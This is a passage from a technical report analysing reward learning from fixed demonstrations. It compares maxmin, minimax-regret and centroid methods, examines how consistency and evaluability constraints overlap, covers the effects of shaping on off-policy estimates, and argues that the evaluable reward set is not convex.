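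Maxmin learning can abandon the expert's route even with a smaller tolerance. Mixtures of the two rewards are also candidates, and with ε = 1, the top route is worth between 89 and 100 under the consistent ones. The bottom route is still worth 90, so maxmin learning chooses it to gain 1 in the worst case, even though this could mean giving up 10.

The answer also depends on which rewards the adversary may use. Huang and colleagues require only that each weight be between −1 and 1. With that restriction, the weights (−1, −1) would be consistent in the treatment example with ε = 0.45. Under these weights, current practice is worth −5.1 and the best treatments, A and C, are worth −5. These weights also give every treatment its lowest possible value, and B's is the lowest, at −6. Maxmin learning would therefore avoid B because it has the highest combined total of relief and freedom from side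 effects. To prevent this, the designer has to state that both features are desirable, which the demonstrations alone don't establish.

### Avoiding unfamiliar terrain

In 2018, Huang and colleagues tested maxmin learning on boards of squares that an agent had to cross to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each type of terrain carried a penalty per square. The expert crossed a 10 × 10 board with four types, whose penalties were 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 board on which a new, fifth type covered 20% of the squares. Over 100 runs, the agent avoided the new type completely and used the other four in much the same proportions as the expert.

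The expert never encountered the fifth terrain, so the demonstrations put no lower limit on its weight, and the adversary can always make it as bad as the permitted range allows. Huang and colleagues gave a comparison agent the true penalties for the four known types and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for the fifth, and this agent sometimes crossed the new terrain. In a version where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maxmin agent kept farther away from the unknown squares, though it still landed on some by accident.

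These results show that the method avoids terrain the expert hasn't seen, but not how much reward the agents lost by avoiding it. Huang and colleagues compare how much of each path crossed each terrain, not how much reward the agents collected. If the fifth terrain were harmless, the detours around it would be wasted.

The cart-pole experiment described earlier gives some idea of how much reward an agent can lose by hedging. The cart earned 1 point for each step without a failure. Huang and colleagues trained expert A with a penalty of 2 for each step at the blue block, and expert B with a bonus of 2 for each step at the yellow one. With only expert A to learn from, the agent stayed away from the yellow block, where each step would have earned 3 points instead of 1. Expert B's demonstrations reduced this caution, but a designer with a fixed archive of demonstrations can't ask for a second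 expert.

### Limiting the loss instead of the worst value

Some of this caution comes from judging a policy by its lowest value. A reward under which every policy does badly can then determine which policy is chosen, even if the policies differ little under that reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the largest loss instead. When the task is to choose a policy, the loss under each reward is the best policy's value minus the chosen policy's value.

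In the two-route example, the measures lead to different choices.

| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Lowest value | Worst result relative to the expert | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Top one time in three | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | −6.7 | 6.7 |

Apprenticeship learning selects the first row, maxmin learning the second, and minimising the largest loss the third. With ε = 1, the smallest worst-case loss is 0.91, which the agent achieves by taking the top route ten times in eleven. This mix seems more sensible than abandoning the expert's route to gain one point.

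If the agent works in the same environment as the experts, copying them loses at most ε, because the experts are within ε of the best policy under every consistent reward. Hedging can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by at most ε compared with imitation. It can help more when the tolerance is large or the environment has changed. In the treatment example with Δ_c = 1.25, the worst-case loss is 0.64 for copying current practice and 0.19 for giving everyone B.

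Even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large to accept. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the feedback, and they show how to compute it when the question is how much better one policy is than another. The consistent rewards give a range of answers. The safest answer is the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the width of the range.

Lazzati and Metelli tested this approach on a simulated road where a fictional person, Alice, valued passing balls, squares and triangles differently. Alice's feedback consisted of one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Under her true reward, always steering right was worth 0.39 more than always steering left. Across the rewards consistent with the feedback, this difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most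 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. In such cases, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee, but only the second is possible with batch data.

### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

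Hedging over a set of rewards still requires deciding which rewards belong in it. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. They compare two rewards that both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so a test that requires the expert to be optimal rejects both, even though the first gives the muffin only 0.01 less than the cake.

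Their alternative is reward compatibility, which scores each reward by the expert's shortfall under it:

score(w) = w·μ − w·μ_b,

where μ belongs to the best policy for w. A lower score means a better fit. The first reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. This shortfall is the quantity that Huang and colleagues limit to ε. If the expert is known to fall short by an amount between L and U, the score is the distance between the shortfall and that interval.

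The score is also much easier to learn than the exact feasible set. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely situations and two actions, where the first action earns θ and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 makes this optimal, but if the expert takes the second action in just one situation, only θ = 0 does. A learner who has missed one situation therefore can't tell whether the feasible set is the whole interval or a single point. But the score for θ = 1 only rises from 0 in the first case to 0.001 in the second. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with suitable linear structure, the number of demonstrations needed for accurate scores grows with the number of features, not the number of situations.

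The designer still has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a set, and the result is the consistent set again. But the scores make mistakes easier to control. Suppose the intended tolerance is 0.45 and the estimated scores are accurate to within 0.05. A cut-off of 0.40 then admits only rewards that belong in the set, while a cut-off of 0.50 admits all of them and some that don't belong.

A reward's score measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under that reward, and batch data can leave it unknown however many records there are. If clinicians always prescribe the same drug, for example, the records can't show whether another drug would have led to a much better outcome. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate two scores for each reward, the best and the worst possible in any environment that agrees with the records. A reward whose worst score is zero certainly makes the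 expert optimal, and one whose best score is zero may do so. (The paper prints the inclusion between these two sets of rewards backwards.) A wide gap between the scores reveals actions missing from the data, but an action with a single record counts as covered, so the gap can't replace an evaluability test, which also has to detect actions with too few records.

A low score doesn't make a reward safe to optimise either. A third reward, which gives the muffin 0.99, the soup 1 and the cake 0, also scores 0.01. Optimising the first reward leads to cake and optimising the third leads to soup, but someone who only eats muffins has revealed nothing about whether cake or soup is better. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a learned reward is safe if every nearly optimal policy under it behaves much like the expert. But such a reward adds little to imitation in the original environment.

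### Planning with the average reward

A designer who wants a single policy can also minimise the average loss over the feasible set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, recommend this as a compromise between using an arbitrary reward from the set, which they consider too optimistic, and planning for the worst reward, which they warn can be "overly conservative" and hard to compute.

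For linear rewards, the calculation is short. Write μ_w for the feature expectations of the best policy for w, and w̄ for the average weights. Then

average of (w·μ_w − w·μ) = average of w·μ_w − w̄·μ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the chosen policy, so the loss is smallest when w̄·μ is largest. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the smallest average loss. The average reward is the centroid, or centre of mass, of the set.

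Suppose a designer has narrowed w₁ to between 0.6 and 0.9 and considers all values in this range equally likely. The centroid is 0.75, which makes A worth 3.25 and B worth 3, so averaging chooses A. Maxmin learning chooses B, because A might be worth only 2.8.

An average over rewards depends on how they are weighted, and equal weights can favor some policies over others. If treatment B scored (2.6, 2.6) instead of (3, 3), it would be best only for w₁ between 0.467 and 0.533. Treating all values of w₁ as equally likely would then imply, before anyone looked at the records, that an optimal expert had only a 7% chance of choosing B. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual choice, a uniform distribution over a box of rewards, has this kind of bias. They replace the box with a region in which every deterministic policy is optimal under the same volume of rewards.

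With this region, the centroid for a deterministic optimal expert assigns 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, it assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. Both centroids can be estimated from the demonstrations alone. If a deterministic optimal expert visits 100 states, and each trajectory has at least a 5% chance of reaching any given one of them, about 152 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

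These centroids mostly reward treatments for being chosen often. Under the maximum-entropy model, the clinicians' choices give A and C each a reward of log 0.45, or −0.80, and B a reward of log 0.10, or −2.30. B comes last, although it is the best treatment at the midpoint of the consistent range, w₁ = 0.5. The formula penalizes B for being chosen rarely and ignores the features. The consistency test only requires the clinicians' average result to be good enough.

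In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli moved an expert's behaviour from one 10 × 10 grid to another in which the arrow controls worked in reverse. The centroid policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited, and so resembled a policy designed to match how often the expert took each action in each cell. This comparison doesn't show whether the policies achieved what the expert wanted, because if the expert pressed "right" to reach something, pressing "right" with reversed controls leads away from it. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier research had considered the logarithmic reward and found that it could cause errors in new environments.

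### Checking a hedged policy on fixed records

Maxmin learning and averaging can both choose a policy without an evaluability test. In the treatment example with Δ_c = 1.25, both choose B, which is worth 0.45 more than current practice under every permitted reward. The uncertainty about the clinicians' goals no longer matters, but the hospital still has only 20 records of B. The relative drop from the estimate to the lower bound is 0.58, above the limit of 0.4.

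The scarcity of records can also change which policy maxmin learning chooses. Huang and colleagues assume that a solver can find the best policy for any reward and calculate its feature expectations. A hospital has to estimate those expectations from its archive. If the archive had happened to contain 16 records of B instead of 20, with 92 each of A and C, importance sampling would estimate B's value at only 2.4. Maxmin learning would then switch to an even mixture of A and C, because it protects against a wrong guess about the reward but not against errors in the estimates.

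As described earlier, requiring an evaluable reward risks a treatment that is worse than current practice under the designer's original weights. One could instead hedge over the rewards and apply the evaluability test to the policy. Suppose the hospital gives B to a random 68% of patients, and A and C to 16% each. This policy is worth 2.84 whatever w₁ is, compared with 2.55 for current practice. If we leave out the last term of the Bernstein bound, as Prasad and colleagues do, its relative drop is just under 0.4 for every consistent w₁, so it passes the test. The policy is worth 0.16 less than B alone, but the hospital's records cover it better. Its lower bound is still only about 1.7, so the records can't establish that it is better than current practice.

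## How far the two sets overlap

A designer needs both constraints only if each one rules out rewards that the other allows. Prasad and colleagues argue that the constraints are not equivalent, and that the overlap depends on how alike the demonstrators are. They measure consistency against average behaviour, so when individual clinicians differ a lot from the average, the records may support evaluating many policies that are inconsistent with it.

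### A map with one demonstrator

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the overlap on a two-dimensional map. An agent moves up, down, left or right in steps of about 0.4, and its reward at position (x, y) is 0.5x + 0.5y, so it should head for the top-right corner. They trained a policy on this reward and recorded 1,000 biased trajectories, in which the agent moved left with a fixed probability and otherwise followed the policy. They then trained a new policy for each of a range of weight vectors and applied both tests.

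The two sets overlapped considerably, but neither contained the other. The evaluable set was more lopsided than the results of the consistency test. Weights that penalise x lead to policies that move left, and the demonstrator's random moves to the left provide some evidence about these policies. Policies that move down had looser lower bounds because the records rarely include such moves.

Both sets shrank to the true weights, (0.5, 0.5), at strict thresholds: Δ_c = 3.0 for consistency and Δ_e = 0.1 for evaluability. This is encouraging, but the map is a favourable case because a single policy, nearly optimal for the true reward, produced every trajectory. The policy that the records cover best is therefore also close to the best policy under the true weights.

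Prasad and colleagues give a similar explanation for the considerable overlap. With one behaviour policy, the trajectories stray little from the average, so the policies that one can evaluate are mostly close to average behaviour. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number or diversity of demonstrators, so the map results can't be used to test it. The ventilator study doesn't clearly support it either, because the two sets overlapped substantially even though many clinicians produced the records. Prasad and colleagues don't give the size of either set.

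### Divided and united clinicians

In the three-treatment example, we can vary only the clinicians. We assume the archive has 200 records, Δ_c = 1.25 and Δ_e = 0.4, and we omit the last term of the Bernstein bound, as Prasad and colleagues do.

With the original, divided clinicians, neither set contains the other, and they share 12.5% of the line, as calculated earlier.

Suppose instead that 90% of the clinicians choose B, 5% choose A and 5% choose C. Current practice is then worth 2.95 for every w₁, so the best treatment may be worth at most 1.25 × 2.95 = 3.6875, and the consistent weights run from 0.104 to 0.896. B has 180 records and passes the evaluability test easily. A and C each have ten records and a relative drop of 0.84, so they fail. The evaluable weights run from 1/3 to 2/3 and are all consistent, so the consistency constraint is redundant for these clinicians.

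Intersection over union, a common measure of overlap, divides the size of the part two sets share by the size of the region they cover together. It is 0 for sets that share nothing and 1 for identical sets. For the divided clinicians, the two sets together cover the whole line, so the measure equals the fraction of the line they share, 0.125. For the united clinicians it is 0.333/0.792, or 0.42.

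This measure treats the two sets alike, so it can't show which constraint is redundant. That requires knowing what share of each set lies inside the other. The table adds a third group of clinicians, who choose each treatment equally often.

| Choices of A, B and C | Consistent w₁ | Evaluable w₁ | Intersection over union | Consistent weights that are evaluable | Evaluable weights that are consistent |
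|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.271 to 0.729 | 0 to 0.333 and 0.667 to 1 | 0.125 | 27% | 19% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.104 to 0.896 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.42 | 42% | 100% |
| One third each | 0.222 to 0.778 | 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 100% | 56% |

The example supports part of what Prasad and colleagues say. The evaluable set is smaller than the consistent set when the clinicians agree and larger when they don't. But the clinicians in the last row vary the most, and their two sets also overlap the most. There, every treatment has enough records, so the evaluability constraint excludes nothing. The overlap is small for the divided clinicians because B has few records and is also the best treatment under the weights that fit average practice most closely. Predicting the overlap therefore requires knowing which policies the demonstrators neglect, as well as how alike they are.

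The answer also changes if we count treatments instead of weights. For the divided clinicians, the consistency test removes 81% of the evaluable weights but no treatments. A and C, the two treatments that are best under some evaluable weights, are each still best under some admissible ones. A designer who only wants a policy for this hospital would have the same two options without the consistency test. The excluded weights would matter if the designer used the reward at a hospital with other treatments.

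### More records and different thresholds

B fails the evaluability test at the divided hospital only because the archive is small. If the clinicians' habits stay the same, B passes once the archive reaches about 415 records, as calculated earlier, or about 790 if we include the last term of the bound. Every weight is then evaluable, so the admissible set is the same as the consistent set.

At the united hospital, the number of records determines which constraint is redundant. With 200 records, the evaluable set lies inside the consistent set, so consistency is redundant. A and C become evaluable at about 880 records, or about 1,620 with the last term included. The consistent set then lies inside the evaluable set, so evaluability is redundant.

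The consistency limits of 0.271 and 0.729 don't loosen in this way with more data. A larger archive gives better estimates of the value of each treatment and of current practice, but the limits depend on how far practice falls short of the best treatment, and recording more of the same practice doesn't change that.

In a very large archive, evaluability matters only for actions that the demonstrators never take, because the results of those actions stay unknown no matter how many records there are. For the same reason, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) conclude in *Offline Inverse RL* that the exact feasible reward set can't in general be learned from fixed data. They instead learn one set that lies inside it and another that contains it.

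The evaluability test of Prasad and colleagues handles missing actions badly if applied literally. If no record matches a policy, importance sampling gives an estimate of 0 from every trajectory. The estimates don't vary, so the lower bound is also 0, and the inequality 0 ≥ (1 − Δ_e) × 0 holds. The policy passes because there is no evidence about it. The upper bound of the consistency test rejects it, since the value of practice divided by an estimate near 0 is very large. That bound can't exclude anything when values are exact, but here it excludes a policy that the evaluability test should have rejected.

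The thresholds matter as much as the data. The next table gives the intersection over union for the divided clinicians with 200 records.

| Δ_c | Δ_e = 0.2 | Δ_e = 0.4 | Δ_e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.46 |
| 1.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 1.57 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The same clinicians and records can thus produce no overlap, complete overlap or almost anything in between. Substantial overlap at one pair of thresholds, such as Δ_c = 1.8 and Δ_e = 0.4 in the ventilator study, is weak evidence that the two constraints generally agree.

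### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which treatment is best, but it can change which weights are consistent. Suppose we add 14 to every reward in the original example. Practice is then worth 16.55 and no treatment is worth more than 18, so the largest possible ratio of best to practice falls from 1.57 to 1.09. At Δ_c = 1.25, every weight is now consistent.

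To see why, write v* for the value of the best policy, v_b for the value of practice and c for the constant. The test (v* + c)/(v_b + c) ≤ Δ_c rearranges to

v* − v_b ≤ (Δ_c − 1)(v_b + c).

The ratio test therefore limits the gap between the best policy and practice, and the limit grows with the constant. With Δ_c = 1.25, the limit is 0.64 without the constant and 4.14 with it, while no treatment beats practice by more than 1.45. To restore the original consistent set, the designer would have to lower Δ_c to about 1.039. In a long sequence of decisions, the constant is added at every step, so with γ = 0.9, adding 14 to each reward adds 140 to every policy's value.

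Huang and colleagues limit the gap directly by requiring v* − v_b ≤ ε. A constant added to the reward appears in both values and cancels if every policy collects it equally often. In a task like Mountain Car, which ends when the car reaches the goal, a positive constant rewards the car for taking longer, so it can change the gap and even the best policy.

The absolute gap depends on the scale of the weights instead. One could avoid both problems by dividing the gap by the difference between the best and the worst policy, but this changes the results considerably. At w₁ = 0.5, practice is worth 2.55, the best treatment 3 and the worst 2.5, so the gap is 90% of that difference. At w₁ = 1 it is only 48%. The weights in the middle of the consistent interval would then fit worst. That may seem reasonable when nine clinicians in ten avoid B, but the normalized gap depends on the worst available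 treatment, which may have little to do with what the clinicians want.

### What the constant did on the map

Prasad and colleagues needed positive values on the map, so they gave every weight vector an extra feature that is always 14, with a weight of 1. With exact values, this should have made the consistency test very easy to pass. A threshold of 17 excludes a reward because of poor demonstrations only if the demonstrator earns less than 6% of the best policy's value, which is hard to do when both receive 14 points from the added feature at every step. Yet they found that only about half of the weights passed at thresholds of 17 and above.

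The likely explanation is that the constant went through importance sampling too. Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that adding a constant to every outcome shifts an importance-sampling estimate by the constant times the average importance weight, which is 1 in expectation but not necessarily in a particular archive.

Suppose chance puts only 15 records of B in the archive of 200. About one archive in seven would have 15 or fewer. The average importance weight for B is then 0.75. Without the constant, the estimate is 2.25 instead of 3, and the ratio of practice to this estimate is 1.13, which passes at Δ_c = 1.25. With the constant, the estimate is 12.75 instead of 17, and the ratio is 1.30, which fails. So the constant that makes every weight consistent when the values are exact can make a weight fail when they are estimated.

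The effect is far larger over many steps. Suppose a policy on the map always moves left, and the demonstrator moved left 10% of the time. Of the 1,000 trajectories, about 100 match the policy for the first step, ten for the first two and one for the first three. The estimate then typically includes the constant for only about three steps, while the demonstrator's value includes it for every step. If the trajectories were fifty steps long, without discounting, the constant alone would make the ratio about 17.

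The result at the strict threshold also fits this explanation. Only the true weights passed at Δ_c = 3.0, though most should have, because the top-right corner is the best destination under any positive weights and the demonstrator should therefore do well under all of them. Unless the grid of weights was very coarse, the others probably failed because a policy that goes right first and then up may reach the same corner without matching the recorded moves, and its estimate then collapses. If so, the consistency test on the map was largely a second test of coverage, and the considerable overlap makes the two ideas seem to agree more than they do.

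The thresholds are also hard to interpret. In the preprint, Prasad and colleagues describe the same results with strict thresholds of ε = 1.0 and Δ = 0.5, and give 17 as the loose value of ε. Under the preprint's formula, ε = 17 would require the best policy's value to be between 1/18 and 1/16 of the value of practice, but the best policy can't be worth less than practice.

### Constants and the noise in an estimate

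A constant has less effect on evaluability. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a formula from which one can work out the effect. If ρ is the importance weight of a record and r its reward, adding C to every reward gives an estimate with variance

(1/N)[Var(ρr) + 2C Cov(ρ, ρr) + C² Var(ρ)].

For a treatment with value v, share p of the records and standard deviation s between patients, the relative drop from the estimate to the lower bound is then

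√[ (2 ln(2/δ)/N) × (1/p − 1 + s²/(p(v + C)²)) ].

The constant reduces only the last part, which comes from differences between patients. For B, with s = 1.5 and 200 records, adding 14 lowers the drop from 0.65 to 0.58. No constant can bring it below 0.576, the part that comes from having only 200 records, so B still fails.

Subtracting a constant before reweighting and adding it back afterwards is much more effective. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, with the best constant, this is at least as accurate in large samples as the self-normalised estimator that Swaminathan and Joachims recommend. That estimator divides by the sum of the importance weights. For B, the best constant is its own value, 3. With this constant, the relative drop falls to 0.30 and B passes. Every weight is then evaluable, although neither the reward nor the records have changed. In practice, the designer has to estimate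 the constant from data, and Jeunen and Gupta suggest using one part of the records for this and another for the evaluation.

### Potential shaping

Constants are a special case of potential shaping, a change that appeared earlier in the discussion of normal cones. It gives each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* contains the proof that this never changes which policy is best. The order of all the other policies also stays the same, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

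In *Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez write any policy's value after shaping as its original value minus the potential of the starting state. If all states have the same potential, shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

Shaping can therefore change the ratio in either direction. At w₁ = 0.5, B is worth 3 and practice 2.55, so the ratio of best to practice is 1.18 and the weights pass at Δ_c = 1.25. With a starting potential of 1, the values become 2 and 1.55 and the ratio rises to 1.29, so the same weights fail. With a starting potential of −14, the ratio falls to 1.03. The difference between the two values is 0.45 in all three cases. A designer who uses the ratio test has to fix the starting potential, most simply at zero.

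Even then, shaping can change the evaluable set. Suppose a protocol has two steps, and following both leads to a final outcome worth 3, with no discounting. Of 200 patients, 80 received the first step and 20 of these also received the second. Only the 20 complete matches contribute a reward to the importance sampling estimate, so the relative drop is 0.576, as it was for B.

If we now give the state after the first step a potential of 3, and the start and the end a potential of zero, a patient who completes the first step receives 3 immediately, and the final reward becomes 3 − 3 = 0. The protocol is still worth 3 and the value of practice is unchanged, so the consistency verdict is the same. But the estimate now uses all 80 patients who received the first step, so the relative drop falls to 0.24 and the reward passes the evaluability test.

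The potential acts as a guess at what a patient would have gained if treatment had kept following the protocol, and a bad guess adds noise. If the outcome were worth 1, the same potential of 3 would raise the relative drop from 0.576 to 1.08. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows, for the related problem of noise in a learning algorithm's updates on a one-step task, that shaping increases the noise if the potential is more than twice the reward. The same rule holds in the two-step example.

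Parbhoo and colleagues used part of the records to find a potential that minimises the noise, and evaluated the policy on the rest. They tested this on a small grid where the agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Their estimates had smaller errors than those from ordinary per-decision importance sampling or from methods that use a model of the policy's value. When the agent received rewards at most steps, their method did about as well as the best of the others. The improvement in the first test is relevant to hospitals because many medical outcomes, such as survival, also come only at the end.

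In *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards*, Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo also choose how strongly to apply the shaping. They subtract its average so that it can't bias the estimate, then multiply the rest by the number that reduces the variance most. The best multiplier can't raise the variance, because a multiplier of zero would leave the estimate unchanged. According to the paper's conference summary, this reduced the error on a sepsis benchmark by three to four orders of magnitude compared with standard methods.

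This approach would also make the evaluability test less arbitrary. Under plain importance sampling, two designers with the same goals can get different results because one of them added a shaping term to the reward. If the estimator fits the best multiple of that term, it removes the same noise for both designers.

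## Whether the sets are convex and can be searched

In the three-treatment example, the admissible weights form two separate intervals, with w₁ from 0.271 to 0.333 and from 0.667 to 0.729. This set isn't convex, because a straight line from one interval to the other passes through weights that fail the evaluability test. But Prasad and colleagues state that the consistent and evaluable sets are both convex, which would make their intersection convex too, and their search for an admissible reward relies on this convexity.

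### How a search uses convexity

There are too many policies to write down every inequality that defines the consistent set, so a search has to test one weight vector at a time. A separation oracle is a routine that either accepts the vector or returns a half-space that contains the whole set but not the vector. Huang and colleagues note that such a half-space always exists if the set is closed and convex. If the set has a gap, there may be no such half-space for a point in the gap. In the example, any half-space that excludes w₁ = 0.5 also excludes one of the two admissible intervals.

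The ellipsoid method uses these answers to search for a point in the set. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the whole set, and queries its centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, the method keeps the half of the ellipsoid inside the returned half-space, encloses it in the smallest possible new ellipsoid, and queries the new centre. With three features, each cut leaves at most 84% of the volume, so a hundred cuts leave less than a ten-millionth. The method stops when the oracle accepts a point or when the ellipsoid is too small to contain the set. It never returns to a region it has discarded, so a single wrong cut can permanently exclude the answer.

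Convexity also guarantees that the average of acceptable weight vectors is acceptable. If a search produces twenty acceptable vectors from a nonconvex set, their average may lie outside the set.

### Safe cuts for the consistent set

Huang and colleagues built a separation oracle for their consistent set out of an ordinary solver. To test weights w′, the oracle finds the best policy for w′, with feature expectations μ′. If this policy beats the experts by no more than ε, the oracle accepts w′. Otherwise it returns the half-space

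w·(μ′ − μ_b) ≤ ε.

The tested weights violate this inequality, but every consistent reward satisfies it, because under a consistent reward no policy outperforms the experts by more than ε. This limit applies to μ′ even though the oracle found it by optimizing an inconsistent reward, because μ′ is still a policy that someone could follow.

The same reasoning applies to the ratio test. In the earlier example of a designer who proposed (0.9, 0.1), the half-space for treatment A limited w₁ to at most 0.729, so one query was enough to find the exact upper end of the consistent interval.

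The first proposition of Prasad and colleagues, that the consistent set is convex given an exact solver, therefore holds. Their constraint uses only the best policy for w, but as in the original version of the test, weights that pass with that policy also pass with every other policy, so the set is still an intersection of half-spaces. The upper bound in the ratio test could have made the set non-convex, but it excludes no weights when values are exact and positive.

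Prasad and colleagues require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. The proposition is true of the weights before this rule is applied, but the vectors that satisfy the rule don't form a convex set. For example, the average of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) is (0.5, 0), whose absolute values sum to 0.5. A search that averages weight vectors therefore has to rescale the result.

### Why the argument fails for the evaluable set

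The second proposition claims that the evaluable set is also convex given an exact solver. Prasad and colleagues rewrite the evaluability test as

w·((1 − Δ_e)μ − μ_lb) ≤ 0,

observe that it is linear in w, and conclude that the earlier argument applies. But μ and μ_lb belong to the best policy for w, so they change when w changes enough to make another policy best. For consistency this doesn't matter, because passing with the best policy implies passing with all the others. Evaluability has no such link between policies. A large number of records of treatment A doesn't help anyone to evaluate treatment B.

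The three-treatment example is a counterexample. The calculation is new to this report. It uses the 200 records with Δ_c = 1.25 and Δ_e = 0.4, and omits the last term of the Bernstein bound.

| Weights | Best treatment | Practice as a share of the best value | Relative drop | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | C | 82% | 0.212 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | 85% | 0.576 | no |
| (0.7, 0.3) | A | 82% | 0.212 | yes |

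The middle row fails even though it is the average of the other two, which both pass. All three rows pass the consistency test, so the middle row fails only because it is outside the evaluable set.

The oracle that Prasad and colleagues describe makes matters worse. If a search queries (0.5, 0.5), the oracle finds that B is best, with μ = (3, 3) and a lower bound of about 1.27 on each feature. Since 0.6 × 3 − 1.27 = 0.53, it returns

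0.53(w₁ + w₂) ≤ 0.

No non-negative weights that sum to 1 satisfy this, so the cut discards every admissible reward. A search that started in the middle of the line would return after one query that no admissible reward exists. A different formula for the cut wouldn't solve the problem, because every half-space that excludes the midpoint also excludes at least one of the intervals.

The preprint may explain how the mistake arose. In it, Prasad and colleagues required the evaluability inequality to hold for every policy, not just the best one. If we correct the reversed inequality sign, that definition gives a convex set and the one-line proof is valid. But in the example, B has too few records under any permitted weights, so the definition rules out all of them. The published definition applies the test only to the best policy, which is far more sensible, but convexity no longer follows.

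The preprint's oracle also returned the wrong half-space when it rejected weights as not evaluable. The half-space came from the consistency test, which those weights had already passed, so it contained the rejected point, and a search could have queried that point repeatedly. The published version returns the evaluability half-space instead.

### A union of cones

For a fixed policy, the weights w in the admissible set must meet three conditions: the policy is best under w, practice does nearly as well, and the policy's lower bound is tight enough. The weights that meet the first condition form the policy's normal cone, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe for general decision problems. The other two conditions also define convex cones, so the weights that meet all three form a convex set.

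The full admissible set is the union of these intersections over all policies. In the example, treatments A and C each contribute a narrow wedge, and B contributes nothing.

Gaps appear only where the best policy changes, not where a weight changes sign. When a weight changes sign, μ_lb switches from the lower to the upper bound of that feature, which puts a bend in the boundary. But for a fixed policy the cone stays convex, because the allowance for error is a sum of terms such as |w₁| and |w₂|, and this sum is never larger for an average of two weight vectors than the average of their two sums.

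The evaluable set has a gap, and so is not convex, when the wedge of a rarely used policy lies between the wedges of two common ones. This seems likely wherever practitioners have split into two camps, because the rarely used policy is then a compromise between them. At the united hospital described earlier, where 90% of clinicians choose B, only B's wedge is evaluable, so the evaluable set is convex. Telling which case applies requires knowing which policies the records cover.

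The same structure appears throughout optimisation. In the example, a permitted weight vector is evaluable exactly when A or C is at least as good as B:

max(1 + 3w₁, 4 − 3w₁) ≥ 3.

Basu, Ryan and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Mixed-integer bilevel representability*, call a set polyhedral reverse-convex if it is defined by requiring the largest of several linear functions to exceed some level. They prove that such sets are finite unions of regions with flat sides, and that every such union can be represented this way. They prove the same for problems in which one party's choice must allow for another party's best response. The designer's position is similar, since the designer picks a reward and the solver responds with the best policy for it.

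### Gaps in the published results

The results of Prasad and colleagues contain gaps of their own. For Acrobot, their strictest thresholds left exactly three weight vectors, including (−0.8, −0.2, 0) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6). Two other vectors lie on the straight line between these:

⅔(−0.8, −0.2, 0) + ⅓(−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) = (−0.6, −0.2, 0.2)

⅓(−0.8, −0.2, 0) + ⅔(−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) = (−0.4, −0.2, 0.4)

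The absolute values of the entries in both vectors sum to 1. If the sweep used steps of 0.2, as all nine published vectors suggest, it tested and rejected both. If the set were convex, they would have passed.

The other two tasks show similar gaps if one also allows rescaling. For Mountain Car, (0.2, 0, 0.8) is a positive combination of the three admitted vectors but isn't admitted itself, and the same is true of (−0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for the HIV simulator. The estimates were noisy and the policies only approximately optimal, so these gaps can't be attributed to the evaluability test in particular. But they show that averaging admitted weights was unsafe in all three tasks.

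### Approximate solvers

Prasad and colleagues warn that the accepted set may not be convex, but they attribute this to approximation. In a large problem, a solver finds only a nearly optimal policy, which makes the oracle a "weird separation oracle", a term Huang and colleagues adopted from auction theory.

Huang and colleagues explain how approximation can make the accepted set non-convex, even for consistency. Suppose two neighbouring weight vectors are both slightly outside the consistent set. If the solver returns a policy somewhat worse than the best for each, the experts seem to be within ε and the oracle accepts both vectors. If the solver then finds a nearly optimal policy for their midpoint, the oracle rejects it.

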